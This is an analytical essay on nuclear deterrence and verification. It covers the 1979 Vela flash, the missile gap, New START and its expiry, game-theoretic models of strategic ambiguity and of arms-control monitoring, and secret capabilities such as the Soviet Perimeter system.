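Israel may have tested a nuclear weapon on 22 September 1979. At 00:53 UTC that day, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic or southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a double flash because an opaque shock front briefly hides the hot gas of the fireball, then becomes transparent and lets the light out again. Wright and De Geer explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that the second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first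 and carries 99% of the energy. The Vela signal was dimmest at 5 milliseconds and reached its second peak at 53, which suggested a small explosion. The CIA asked three scientists to review the data, and in October they reported that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion, with a yield of 1.5 to 2 kilotons. One of them, the weapons physicist Richard Garwin, put the odds at two to one in favour.

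The White House appointed a second panel, led by Jack Ruina of MIT, which reached the opposite conclusion in 1980. The satellite had two light sensors of different sensitivity. Their readings agreed during the first pulse but diverged during the second, as one would expect if the light came from something close to the satellite. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. Garwin also sat on this panel and signed its report.

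Wright and De Geer think a meteoroid is much less likely than the Ruina panel supposed. Solar panels covered most of the satellite, so most of the debris would have flown away from the sensors' field of view. The sensors' readings had also diverged during a confirmed French test in 1974, though only after about 100 milliseconds. When the panel compared the 1979 signal with twelve earlier explosions, it cut off the records of those explosions where this kind of divergence usually began. That weakens the panel's main objection, but it does not explain why the divergence started earlier in 1979, which Wright and De Geer attribute to the satellite's age.

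A companion article, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018), argues that two other kinds of evidence point to the same event. Thyroid glands from some Australian sheep contained iodine-131, a short-lived radioactive product of nuclear fission, and the sheep could have grazed under fallout from a test in the southern Indian Ocean. The US Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sounds to the area around the Prince Edward Islands, which belong to South Africa. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A double-flash from the past and Israel's nuclear arsenal* (2018) calls this work "dispositive". That is too strong, because the laboratory's 300-page report remains secret and outsiders cannot check its analysis of the sounds.

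The search for other evidence mostly failed. Air Force flights found no fallout, but they did not begin for several days, and a report of radioactive rain in New Zealand was mistaken. The National Security Agency found no relevant communications. In *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr report on a 2019 meeting where former officials and scientists were still arguing. Richard Muller, a member of the Ruina panel, called the likelihood of a nuclear explosion "as close to zero as it gets" and said that natural events often produced double pulses. But De Geer cited a report from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, that identified only one earlier case.

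Politics cast doubt on the panel's neutrality. President Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months before the flash, and proof of an Israeli test might have obliged him to impose sanctions on Israel. Alden Mullins, a former weapons-laboratory analyst, recalled Ruina saying in 1985 that his job had been to look for an explanation other than a nuclear explosion. Muller rejected any suggestion of political pressure. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test.

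Officials first suspected South Africa, but its programme had probably not produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb by then. Israel remains the most common suspect, and no government has claimed responsibility. *The Vela Incident*, an overview from September 2026, still treats the matter as unresolved. On the available evidence, a small nuclear test seems more likely than a meteoroid. If Israel did carry out a test, it did little to make the Israeli nuclear threat more believable, because governments that already thought Israel had the bomb needed no further proof and anyone who doubted it could cite the Ruina panel.

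### South Africa and Pakistan

South Africa had come under suspicion because a Soviet satellite found a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977. Under international pressure, the government cancelled the test it had planned there but went on building bombs, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* describes a three-phase plan from 1978. At first South Africa would neither admit nor deny having nuclear weapons. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would consider telling the United States or other powers privately, hoping they would intervene. If they did not, it would consider a public demonstration, perhaps an underground test.

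In the first phase, the plan could deter only a state that already suspected South Africa of having nuclear weapons. The government never publicly moved beyond that phase, so nobody knows whether a private disclosure would have worked. It dismantled its six finished bombs and a partly built seventh in 1990 and 1991, according to South African History Online, and President F. W. de Klerk did not publicly reveal them until March 1993.

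Pakistan revealed more of its capability. Its enrichment plant at Kahuta was publicly known, and in 1983 its scientists began "cold tests", exploding a bomb's conventional charges without its nuclear core. In 1987 its ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, told *Time* magazine that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which by law ended most American aid. This decision was better evidence of Pakistan's capability than Zia's boast because it hurt both countries.

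India and Pakistan did not go to war during a crisis over Kashmir in 1990. As in 1973, the outcome has more than one possible explanation. Some scholars credit the fear of nuclear escalation, while others credit American diplomacy or doubt that either country meant to attack.

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and an Indian minister warned Pakistan that the situation in Kashmir had changed. Pakistan responded with tests on 28 and 30 May. Its leaders were under heavy pressure at home to match India, which suggests that remaining untested becomes harder once a rival has tested. Because of that pressure, their decision does not prove that India had doubted Pakistan's bomb. Fighting continued after the tests. Pakistani troops crossed the dividing line in Kashmir the following year, and India fought to drive them back.

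### What can stand in for a test

How much a state needs to prove without a test depends partly on its weapon's design. The Hiroshima bomb was a gun-type weapon, which fired one piece of enriched uranium down a barrel into another. The pieces could sustain an explosive chain reaction only when brought together. The design was simple enough for its makers to trust without a full test, and they had little enriched uranium to spare for one. They did test a plutonium bomb in July 1945, because it relied on the much harder technique of implosion, in which explosives must squeeze the metal evenly from all sides.

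South Africa chose the gun-type design. Its scientists briefly started a chain reaction in a device at their Pelindaba site, without an explosion, and considered this enough to show that the design would work, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*. The drawback of the design is that it requires a lot of uranium. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms, while the bomb dropped on Nagasaki needed only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

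Making the uranium or plutonium is usually harder than designing a simple bomb, so outsiders can learn a lot from how much a state produces. A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day. If it runs at 40 megawatts for 300 days a year, it makes about:

**40 × 300 × 1 gram = 12 kilograms of plutonium a year**

At 5 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for slightly more than two bombs a year. An estimate like this cannot show that anyone has built a bomb, but unlike a single test, it sets a rough upper limit on how many there could be.

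Leaks can reveal the steps between running a reactor and having a bomb. Vanunu's photographs showed equipment inside the plant that no satellite could have seen, and Israel made his story more believable by abducting and imprisoning him. But a government can plant a false leak, so outsiders need to check any leak against what they already know about the country's reactors and missiles.

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, but it maintains designs that it tested before then. In place of new tests, its scientists use computer models to predict how ageing parts will behave. They also carry out subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They can check the models against data from more than 1,000 past tests, which a state that has never tested cannot do. Even so, they are less confident in a design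 the more it differs from those the country has tested.

### When doubt can replace weapons

A state might also keep its rivals uncertain about whether it has nuclear weapons without building any. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) uses a game between two countries to analyze when this makes sense. A small power first decides whether to try to build advanced weapons, and the attempt may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack.

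The small power is probably ordinary, but there is a small chance that it is "crazy", meaning that it might do something like share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors cannot detect whether it is crazy. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that attacks even an armed state, or an opportunist that attacks if it knows the small power is unarmed but not if it knows that an ordinary small power is armed.

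If the big power always learns whether a small power is armed, an unarmed state has no protection from opportunists, so every small power tries to build weapons. If inspections never happen, an unarmed state can still deter opportunists because it might be armed, so it has less reason to build weapons. An armed state also stays silent, because the big power would think a state that revealed its weapons was crazy.

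To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that trying to build weapons lowers the small power's payoff by 2.56 and succeeds 80% of the time. The small power loses 10 if it is attacked, but weapons would recover 8 of that. The big power loses 10 if it attacks an armed state. If it leaves an armed state alone, it loses 1 when that state is ordinary and 12 when that state is crazy, which has a 5% chance. The big power's benefit from attacking is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and only the big power knows it.

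When nobody can see the weapons, having them does not make an attack less likely, but an ordinary small power can expect them to save it 80% × 8 = 6.4 if an attack comes. Building is worthwhile only if the chance of attack is above 2.56 ÷ 6.4, or 40%. The chance settles at 40% because at a higher chance every small power would build, making the big power more cautious, while at a lower chance only crazy ones would build, making it bolder. Ordinary small powers then build about 30% of the time.

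| | Inspections reveal everything | Inspections never happen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small power is armed | 80% | 27% |
| Chance that the big power attacks | 16% | 40% |
| Ordinary small power's expected loss | 3.7 | 4.0 |

With these numbers the big power prefers ambiguity, whatever its type, because it is much less likely to face an armed opponent. The small power saves money on weapons but loses slightly overall, because opportunists sometimes attack it even when it is armed. With other numbers the small power can gain too. Baliga and Sjöström show that the big power can sometimes use a tough message to obtain inspections when it most wants them, but doing so always makes the small power more likely to build weapons.

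### Iraq's missing weapons

Saddam Hussein tried something like this and lost. According to Baliga and Sjöström, he told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had been especially worried about looking weak to Iran. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state facing one adversary that is inclined to attack if the state is weak and another that is inclined to attack if the state is developing a strong force. Ambiguity can be a reasonable choice for such a state, but either adversary may still attack.

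For Iraq the second danger was the United States. Saddam let UN inspectors return in November 2002, and they found no stockpiles of the weapons that American officials had described, but after years of Iraqi concealment Washington did not accept this as proof that there were none. The United States invaded in March 2003, and investigators later found no stockpiles either. In Baliga and Sjöström's model inspectors can settle the question at once, but real inspectors have to search an entire country and can always have missed something.

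The invasion only partly tests deterrence by doubt, because American intelligence agencies were quite confident in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but judged that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon. American troops prepared for chemical attacks and invaded anyway. In the inequality set out earlier, the belief that Iraq had these weapons did not raise the expected damage much, while fear of what Iraq might build or pass to terrorists raised the perceived gain from attacking.

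Israel's rivals had much better grounds for expecting a nuclear reply. They knew about the Dimona reactor and Israel's missiles, and after 1986 they also had Vanunu's photographs. The testing condition therefore holds only in a weaker form. Rivals need grounds for believing that the weapon exists and would work, and a test is one way to provide them. Known production of enriched uranium may be nearly enough for a simple gun-type bomb, but a new and complicated warhead from a state that has never tested leaves much more room for doubt.

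## Counting missiles, submarines and bombers

A rival who accepts that a state's bombs work must still judge how many would survive an attack, which depends partly on how many there are. Countability is how well a rival can establish the number of weapons. Locatability is how well the rival can find each weapon at a given moment, precisely enough to destroy it. A state with a large arsenal does best if its weapons are easy to count, which discourages a surprise attack, and hard to locate, which makes such an attack more difficult.

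Ballistic-missile submarines come close to this ideal. A shipyard needs years to build one, and a rival can photograph it in the yard or in port and count its missile hatches. Long before satellites, the British Admiralty expected to learn soon enough of any foreign battleship or submarine under construction, as Coe and Vaynman recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Once a submarine dives, seawater blocks light and radar, and sonar can detect a quiet vessel only at limited range. Britain and France are each publicly known to have four missile submarines, and each tries to keep at least one at sea at all times. The single submarine that Gallois imagined for Denmark would have spent part of its life in port for repairs, where one bomb could destroy it.

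| Weapon | How easily a rival can count it | How easily a rival can find it to attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Missile in a fixed silo | Easily, from satellites | Easily, so it relies on thick concrete |
| Missile submarine | Easily, in the shipyard and in port | Very hard at sea |
| Missile on a truck | Harder, since garages and forests hide it | Hard once it leaves its base |
| Bomber | Easily, on airfields | Easily until it takes off |

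### How a wrong count changes the odds

Suppose an attacker can destroy each of a state's weapons with a probability of 0.95, and that success or failure against one weapon has no bearing on the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each weapon:

**chance of destroying all *n* weapons = 0.95ⁿ**

| Weapons | Chance that the attacker destroys them all | Average number of survivors |
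|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 36% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 200 | 0.004% | 10 |

Now suppose the state has 100 weapons but has hidden them so well that its rival believes there are only 20. The rival would estimate its chance of escaping retaliation altogether at 36%, when the true chance is 0.6%.

Whether that mistake undoes deterrence depends on the stakes. We can see this in the inequality from the first section by assuming that any surviving weapon would work, that the attacker puts the other two probabilities at 80% each, and that the gain from attacking is 10. If retaliation would do 20 units of damage, the correct count gives an expected punishment of 12.7, which is enough to deter, but the wrong count gives only 8.2, less than the gain. At 1,000 units of damage, the expected punishment is over 400 with either count. A wrong count is therefore most dangerous when the damage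 is modest or the gain looks enormous, as it might to a leader who thinks the other side is about to strike first.

These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If the state carries its 100 missiles on five submarines, the attacker has to sink only five submarines, and the chance of destroying everything rises from 0.6% to 77%. A hidden flaw can have a similar effect. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the attacker has found a way to block the order to fire, which would disable every weapon at once. Otherwise each weapon faces an independent 94.4% risk, so its overall risk is still about 95%. The chance of losing all 100 rises from 0.6% to about 10%, while the chance of losing all 20 rises only from 36% to 38%. Adding more weapons of the same kind therefore gives little protection against a shared flaw. This is one argument for spreading an arsenal across bombers,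 silos and submarines, which are less likely to fail for the same reason.

### The missile gap

American intelligence made a very large error in counting Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch clearly showed that the rocket worked, but not how many the Soviet Union had.

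In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history of the episode, describes an internal paper from that June that accepted the claim as fact (Parkinson and Potter, 2011). The table compares the forecasts that American agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

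| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Main US forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

Khrushchev's boast fits Fearon's description of cheap talk, but the analysts had better reasons to expect a large force. The Soviets kept testing the missile, which Americans called the SS-6, and countries usually stop testing weapons they don't plan to deploy. So the analysts estimated how many missiles one or two factories could produce. But the SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds and used fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, and Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few while they developed a smaller missile. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and they estimated the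 Soviet ICBM force more accurately.

By April 1960 an American working group had checked about 95 suspected Soviet launch areas and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. A CIA analyst, Roland Inlow, calculated that a large missile programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have left some trace. The Air Force replied that the search was missing the evidence. Neither side could prove its case, because the U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. According to a CIA briefing note, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy had estimated in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 50 missiles by mid-1961, while the CIA estimated 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force's bomber and missile programmes had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat.

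Corona, a secret programme of satellites that dropped their film back to Earth in capsules, ended the deadlock. It returned its first usable pictures of the Soviet Union in August 1960 and photographed an ICBM site that December. Its pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, said that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to create the impression of a huge programme that hardly existed.

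In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. According to the estimate, reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. They therefore had reason to treat a failure to find missiles as evidence that there were few. The Air Force still dissented and put the number at about 50. The agencies' estimate was itself several times too high for 1961, but their new forecast for mid-1963, 75 to 125 launchers, turned out to be right.

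### What the error cost

On 21 October 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union. He gave numbers for the bombers, including 600 heavy ones, but said only that the Pentagon protected the force through "hardening, concealment and mobility". According to excerpts in Time, he claimed that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first.

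In an interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric later said that one purpose of the speech was to influence Moscow during the crisis over access to Berlin. According to a letter from Columbia University in the National Library of Medicine's collections, American officials also briefed their NATO allies in detail, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of those governments. The letter summarizes the message to Moscow as "we know what you have".

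By then the false count had done damage. The United States sent Gary Powers's U-2 over the Soviet Union on 1 May 1960 to look for missile sites, and its loss ended the flights there and helped to wreck a summit in Paris two weeks later. The supposed gap also strengthened the case for a rapid American build-up, though it cannot explain all of it. Gilpatric told WGBH that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the United States was ahead, yet in his speech that October he still announced faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and a larger production capacity for Minuteman missiles.

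Khrushchev's exaggeration probably helped to deter the United States for as long as Americans believed it. When they stopped believing it, they knew his force was small. According to The American Prospect (1994), which published a record of the officers' briefing to President Kennedy, some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently thought in July 1961 that the United States would have enough of a lead for a successful first strike in late 1963. By the earlier arithmetic, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each ICBM launcher would have an 81% chance of destroying all four. But the Soviet Union also had bombers, submarines and about 250 shorter-range launchers, most of them within reach of Europe, so it could still have retaliated terribly after a successful strike on its ICBMs. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because this weakness had been exposed.

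### Counting by agreement

National technical means are the satellites, radars and other sensors of its own that a state uses to monitor a rival without entering the rival's territory. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the first agreements on nuclear arsenals possible. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, when neither superpower could check the other well enough from outside, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved.

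The 1972 agreements, known together as SALT I, restricted missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as the satellites that photographed missile bases, and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The agreements counted silos and submarine launch tubes because satellites could see them, but did not count spare missiles in warehouses.

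By then both countries were fitting several warheads to one missile, and a photograph of a silo lid cannot show how many are underneath. Telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its makers during a test flight, provided some of the missing information. A rival who intercepts them can work out how much the missile can lift and how many warheads it releases. The Soviet Union began encrypting some of its telemetry in the 1970s, and later treaties restricted the practice. New START, the last of these treaties, provided for the two countries to exchange telemetry from up to five test flights a year.

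New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year they exchanged lists of their weapons, with a serial number for each missile and bomber, and they notified each other when weapons moved between bases or left service. Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and the hosts opened its nose, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without seeing how they were built. The exchanges did not reveal the locations of submarines on patrol.

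The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. It needed this artificial rule because bombers are not normally kept loaded with nuclear weapons, so an inspector who counted the weapons aboard would usually record zero. Sixty bombers with room for 16 weapons each would have counted as 60 warheads, though they could deliver 960. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports an estimate of about 1,700 deployed warheads for each country. The bomber rule helps explain how outside experts could make that estimate without accusing either country of breaking the limit of 1,550.

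### After New START

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but most of the counting had stopped earlier. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and the data exchanges ended, though both governments said they were still observing the limits. Putin offered to observe them for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump did not accept the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

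The United States and Russia still have their satellites, radars and listening posts, but New START's ban on interfering with them lapsed with the treaty. A 1988 agreement under which they notify each other before launching long-range missiles did not depend on New START. They also agreed to restore a high-level link between their armed forces that had been suspended since 2021.

National technical means are still good at counting silos, submarines and bombers but poor at counting warheads. A missile that carries one warhead looks the same from above after technicians fit two more. Doing this to 400 missiles would add 800 warheads with no visible change to the silos. In 2021 American researchers used commercial satellite photographs to find more than 200 new silos in China's deserts, but a photograph of a closed silo cannot show whether there is a missile inside.

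These gaps are unlikely to tempt the United States or Russia into a first strike, because both have submarines at sea and far more weapons than an attacker could expect to destroy. The more likely danger is that analysts who cannot rule out a large build-up will plan for one, as they did in 1960.

Talks on a replacement have barely begun. In February, American and Russian negotiators agreed in Abu Dhabi that talks should start soon. In August, a source told Chernenko that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

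The November summit of Trump, Xi and Putin set no limits either. However, Xi's statement for it did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But China has less reason than the others to accept limits, because its arsenal of more than 600 warheads is much smaller than theirs, according to the Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Trump said on the day of the summit that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons. A country would need about 200 to have ten left after an attack that destroyed 95% of its force.

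### When being counted is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money, because the inspections needed to rule out cheating would also show a rival where and how to attack. The usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect everywhere.

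In their model, one state might build weapons secretly and another monitors it. A deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state would not rather use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces, which is the security requirement. Leaving out the discount that they apply to future payoffs, the first requirement is:

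**[p + t × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × B − c**

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapons within a given period, and *t* is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. The term in square brackets is the chance that cheating comes to light, either because monitors catch it or because the new weapons appear. *S* is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, which the cheater would lose. *B* is the benefit of getting the weapons, and *c* is the cost of trying.

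Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 10, *B* is 60 and *c* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, monitors must detect at least 44% of unsuccessful efforts. If it has a 15% chance, they must detect at least 76%. Suppose also that any monitoring good enough to detect more than 60% would reveal so much that the monitoring state would prefer to attack. A deal is then possible only for the weapon that is slower to develop.

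Satellites often avoid the problem because they need no help or new access from the other side. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies on such methods a closed deal, and one that needs the other side's cooperation an open deal. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had to be open because it banned missiles on trucks, which could drive away at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that this would let Soviet inspectors into its own most sensitive factories. The negotiators settled for less access, including a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones.

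Iraq had no such compromise available. Inspectors looking for hidden weapons needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Coe and Vaynman think this danger to his security explains his obstruction better than a wish to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons, the motive that Baliga and Sjöström emphasize. Iraq blocked inspectors mostly at sites connected with his personal security, which supports Coe and Vaynman's explanation, though he could have had both motives.

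The model assumes that monitors can miss real cheating but never report cheating that isn't happening. In practice, such false reports mattered a great deal. American analysts in 1960 credited the Soviet Union with missiles it had never deployed, and in 2002 they credited Iraq with weapons it no longer had. In both cases they filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions, which a country that wants to be left alone cannot always correct safely.

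The trade-off may explain only part of the present impasse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification becomes the obstacle only once rivals are open to a deal, and New START partly bears this out. Its inspections had worked for years, and the dispute over a successor has mostly been about which countries should join. Yet when Putin suspended the treaty, he said that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Whatever his other motives, he was appealing to the security requirement, because a level of access that seemed safe in 2010 no longer seemed safe during a war.

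Baker (2023) is more optimistic in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which examines whether similar methods could count data centres and chips. Baker notes that Washington and Moscow eventually told each other where their nuclear bases were, and finds no known major failure in the strongest of their verification systems. Those governments could accept the risk of disclosure because they had submarines at sea and hundreds of other weapons. A state with ten missiles on a single base would be revealing the location of its whole deterrent.

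Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks nothing like civilian equipment. The trade-off is worst for a weapon that stops working once the enemy knows about it, because an inspector who confirmed that it exists would help to disarm it.

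## Weapons that lose their value when revealed

A clandestine capability is a military capability that loses effectiveness once the rival learns of it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of alleged American efforts to use hacking and electronic interference to stop North Korean missiles from launching. If North Korea learned which weaknesses the Americans meant to exploit, it could fix them. Israel's nuclear weapons are not clandestine in this sense, because they would explode whether or not Israel admitted to having them. Nor is a missile submarine, because counting its missile hatches in port doesn't help a rival find it at sea.

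A state that hides a capability to keep it effective cannot also use it to deter. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, quotes George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser: "There's no deterrence in a black [secret] program."

### The Soviet doomsday machine

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth after any American nuclear attack. A rogue American general sends his bombers before the Soviets have announced the machine. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it.

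Twenty years later the Soviet Union had a real and less extreme version, called Perimeter, and did keep it secret. Perimeter was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership in Moscow. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, revealed how it worked. In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Instruments at the station would then register any nearby nuclear explosions and any break in communications with the general staff. If both occurred, the station would send a launch order to special rockets up to 600 miles away. During a 30-minute flight over the Soviet missile fields, radio transmitters on these rockets would order the nuclear missiles below to fire.

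On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two missiles that the Soviets fired 40 minutes apart, but did not recognize the launches as a test of this system. They looked routine, but the first missile was a communications rocket that passed a launch order to the second. A test may therefore fail to convince a rival who sees it but does not understand its purpose.

Accounts differ on how much Perimeter left to machines. Blair describes a small team carrying out mechanical procedures while equipment did the rest. The journalist David Hoffman (West Hawaii Today, 2012) describes duty officers in a deep bunker who might have to decide whether to launch. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that former Soviet officials also disagreed. General Andrian Danilevich said the military had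 abandoned a fully automatic trigger as too dangerous and unreliable, while several others said it was in place but would be switched on only in a crisis.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped perfect Perimeter and later shared details with Blair, told Hoffman that keeping it secret was utter stupidity. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, interviewed by Raz (2009) for NPR, suggested several reasons for the secrecy. One was habit, since the Soviet government was so secretive that it did not even tell its own arms negotiators about the system. Another was fear that the Americans would disable, trick or destroy it. Thompson also argued that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders rather than American ones. If radar showed incoming missiles, they might think they had ten minutes to decide whether to fire. Knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died, they could wait to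 see whether the warning was false.

Fear of countermeasures is a good reason to hide the station's location and radio frequencies, but a weaker reason to hide the system's existence. The wish to restrain Soviet leaders explains why the Soviets might have wanted Perimeter even if the Americans never heard of it, but not why they would want to keep it secret. The United States openly kept a command post in the air for much the same purpose as Perimeter, because it wanted Moscow to know that destroying Washington would not prevent retaliation. Habit therefore probably explains much of the Soviet secrecy. Perimeter was at most partly a clandestine capability, and the Soviets could have announced its existence while keeping the technical details secret.

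### When disclosure pays

Announcing the doomsday machine might not have been enough, since an American general in Kubrick's film dismisses it as a communist trick. Green and Long use this scene to show why it is difficult to deter a rival with a clandestine capability. The rival does not fear a capability it does not know about, and it may not believe a mere claim that one exists. If the owner proves the claim, the rival may learn enough to counter the capability.

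Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states should keep secret any capabilities that lose their value when revealed. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that the case for secrecy is weaker in long peacetime competitions than in crises and wars. Revealing a weapon makes a state look stronger, which may discourage its rivals and reassure its allies for years, and the weapon might never have been used anyway. Whether this benefit outweighs the lost military advantage depends mainly on how unique the capability is and how readily the rival can counter it. A state loses less by revealing a capability if it has another way of doing the same job.

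In simplified form, disclosure makes sense when:

**B > q × p × (V − R)**

Here *B* is the political benefit of disclosure and *q* is the chance of a war while the weapon is still useful. *p* is the chance that, if there is a war, the rival will have countered the weapon by then because of the disclosure. *V* is the weapon's value in that war and *R* is the value of the best substitute.

Suppose a weapon is worth 1,000 in a war that has a 10% chance of happening. A substitute, if there is one, is worth 800. A quick rival has a 90% chance of countering the weapon in time, and a slow rival has a 20% chance.

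| | Quick rival | Slow rival |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if there is no substitute | 90 | 20 |
| Expected loss if there is a good substitute | 18 | 4 |

If disclosure is worth 10, the state should reveal the weapon only when it has a substitute and the rival is slow. If disclosure is worth 30, the state should reveal it unless it has no substitute and the rival is quick.

A crisis makes the weapon more valuable by making war more likely, but it also gives the rival less time to respond. If the chance of war rose from 10% to 50% while a quick rival's chance of countering the weapon fell from 90% to 18%, the expected loss would stay at 90. Secrecy is therefore not always best in a crisis. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, identify situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis to avoid direct military action, make brinkmanship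 less risky, or make up for weakness on the battlefield.

Green and Long illustrate the extremes with two American cases from the 1980s. In one, East German intelligence sources described a secret American programme called CANOPY WING, which was meant to interfere with the Soviet command system, including its control of nuclear forces. The United States had good reason to hide it, because the capability was unique and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. The secret evidently leaked, since the evidence comes from East Germany, and Green and Long think the Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses in their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

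The United States made the opposite choice in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence radio conversations, which showed that Moscow was lying about what had happened. The United States had other ways of listening, and the powerful Soviet bureaucracy, which disliked reform, would have found it hard to change its codes and procedures. These facts fit the theory, although the administration was angry and the disaster was large, so it might have released the recordings even if it had stood to lose more intelligence.

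### Copying, and the costs of secrecy

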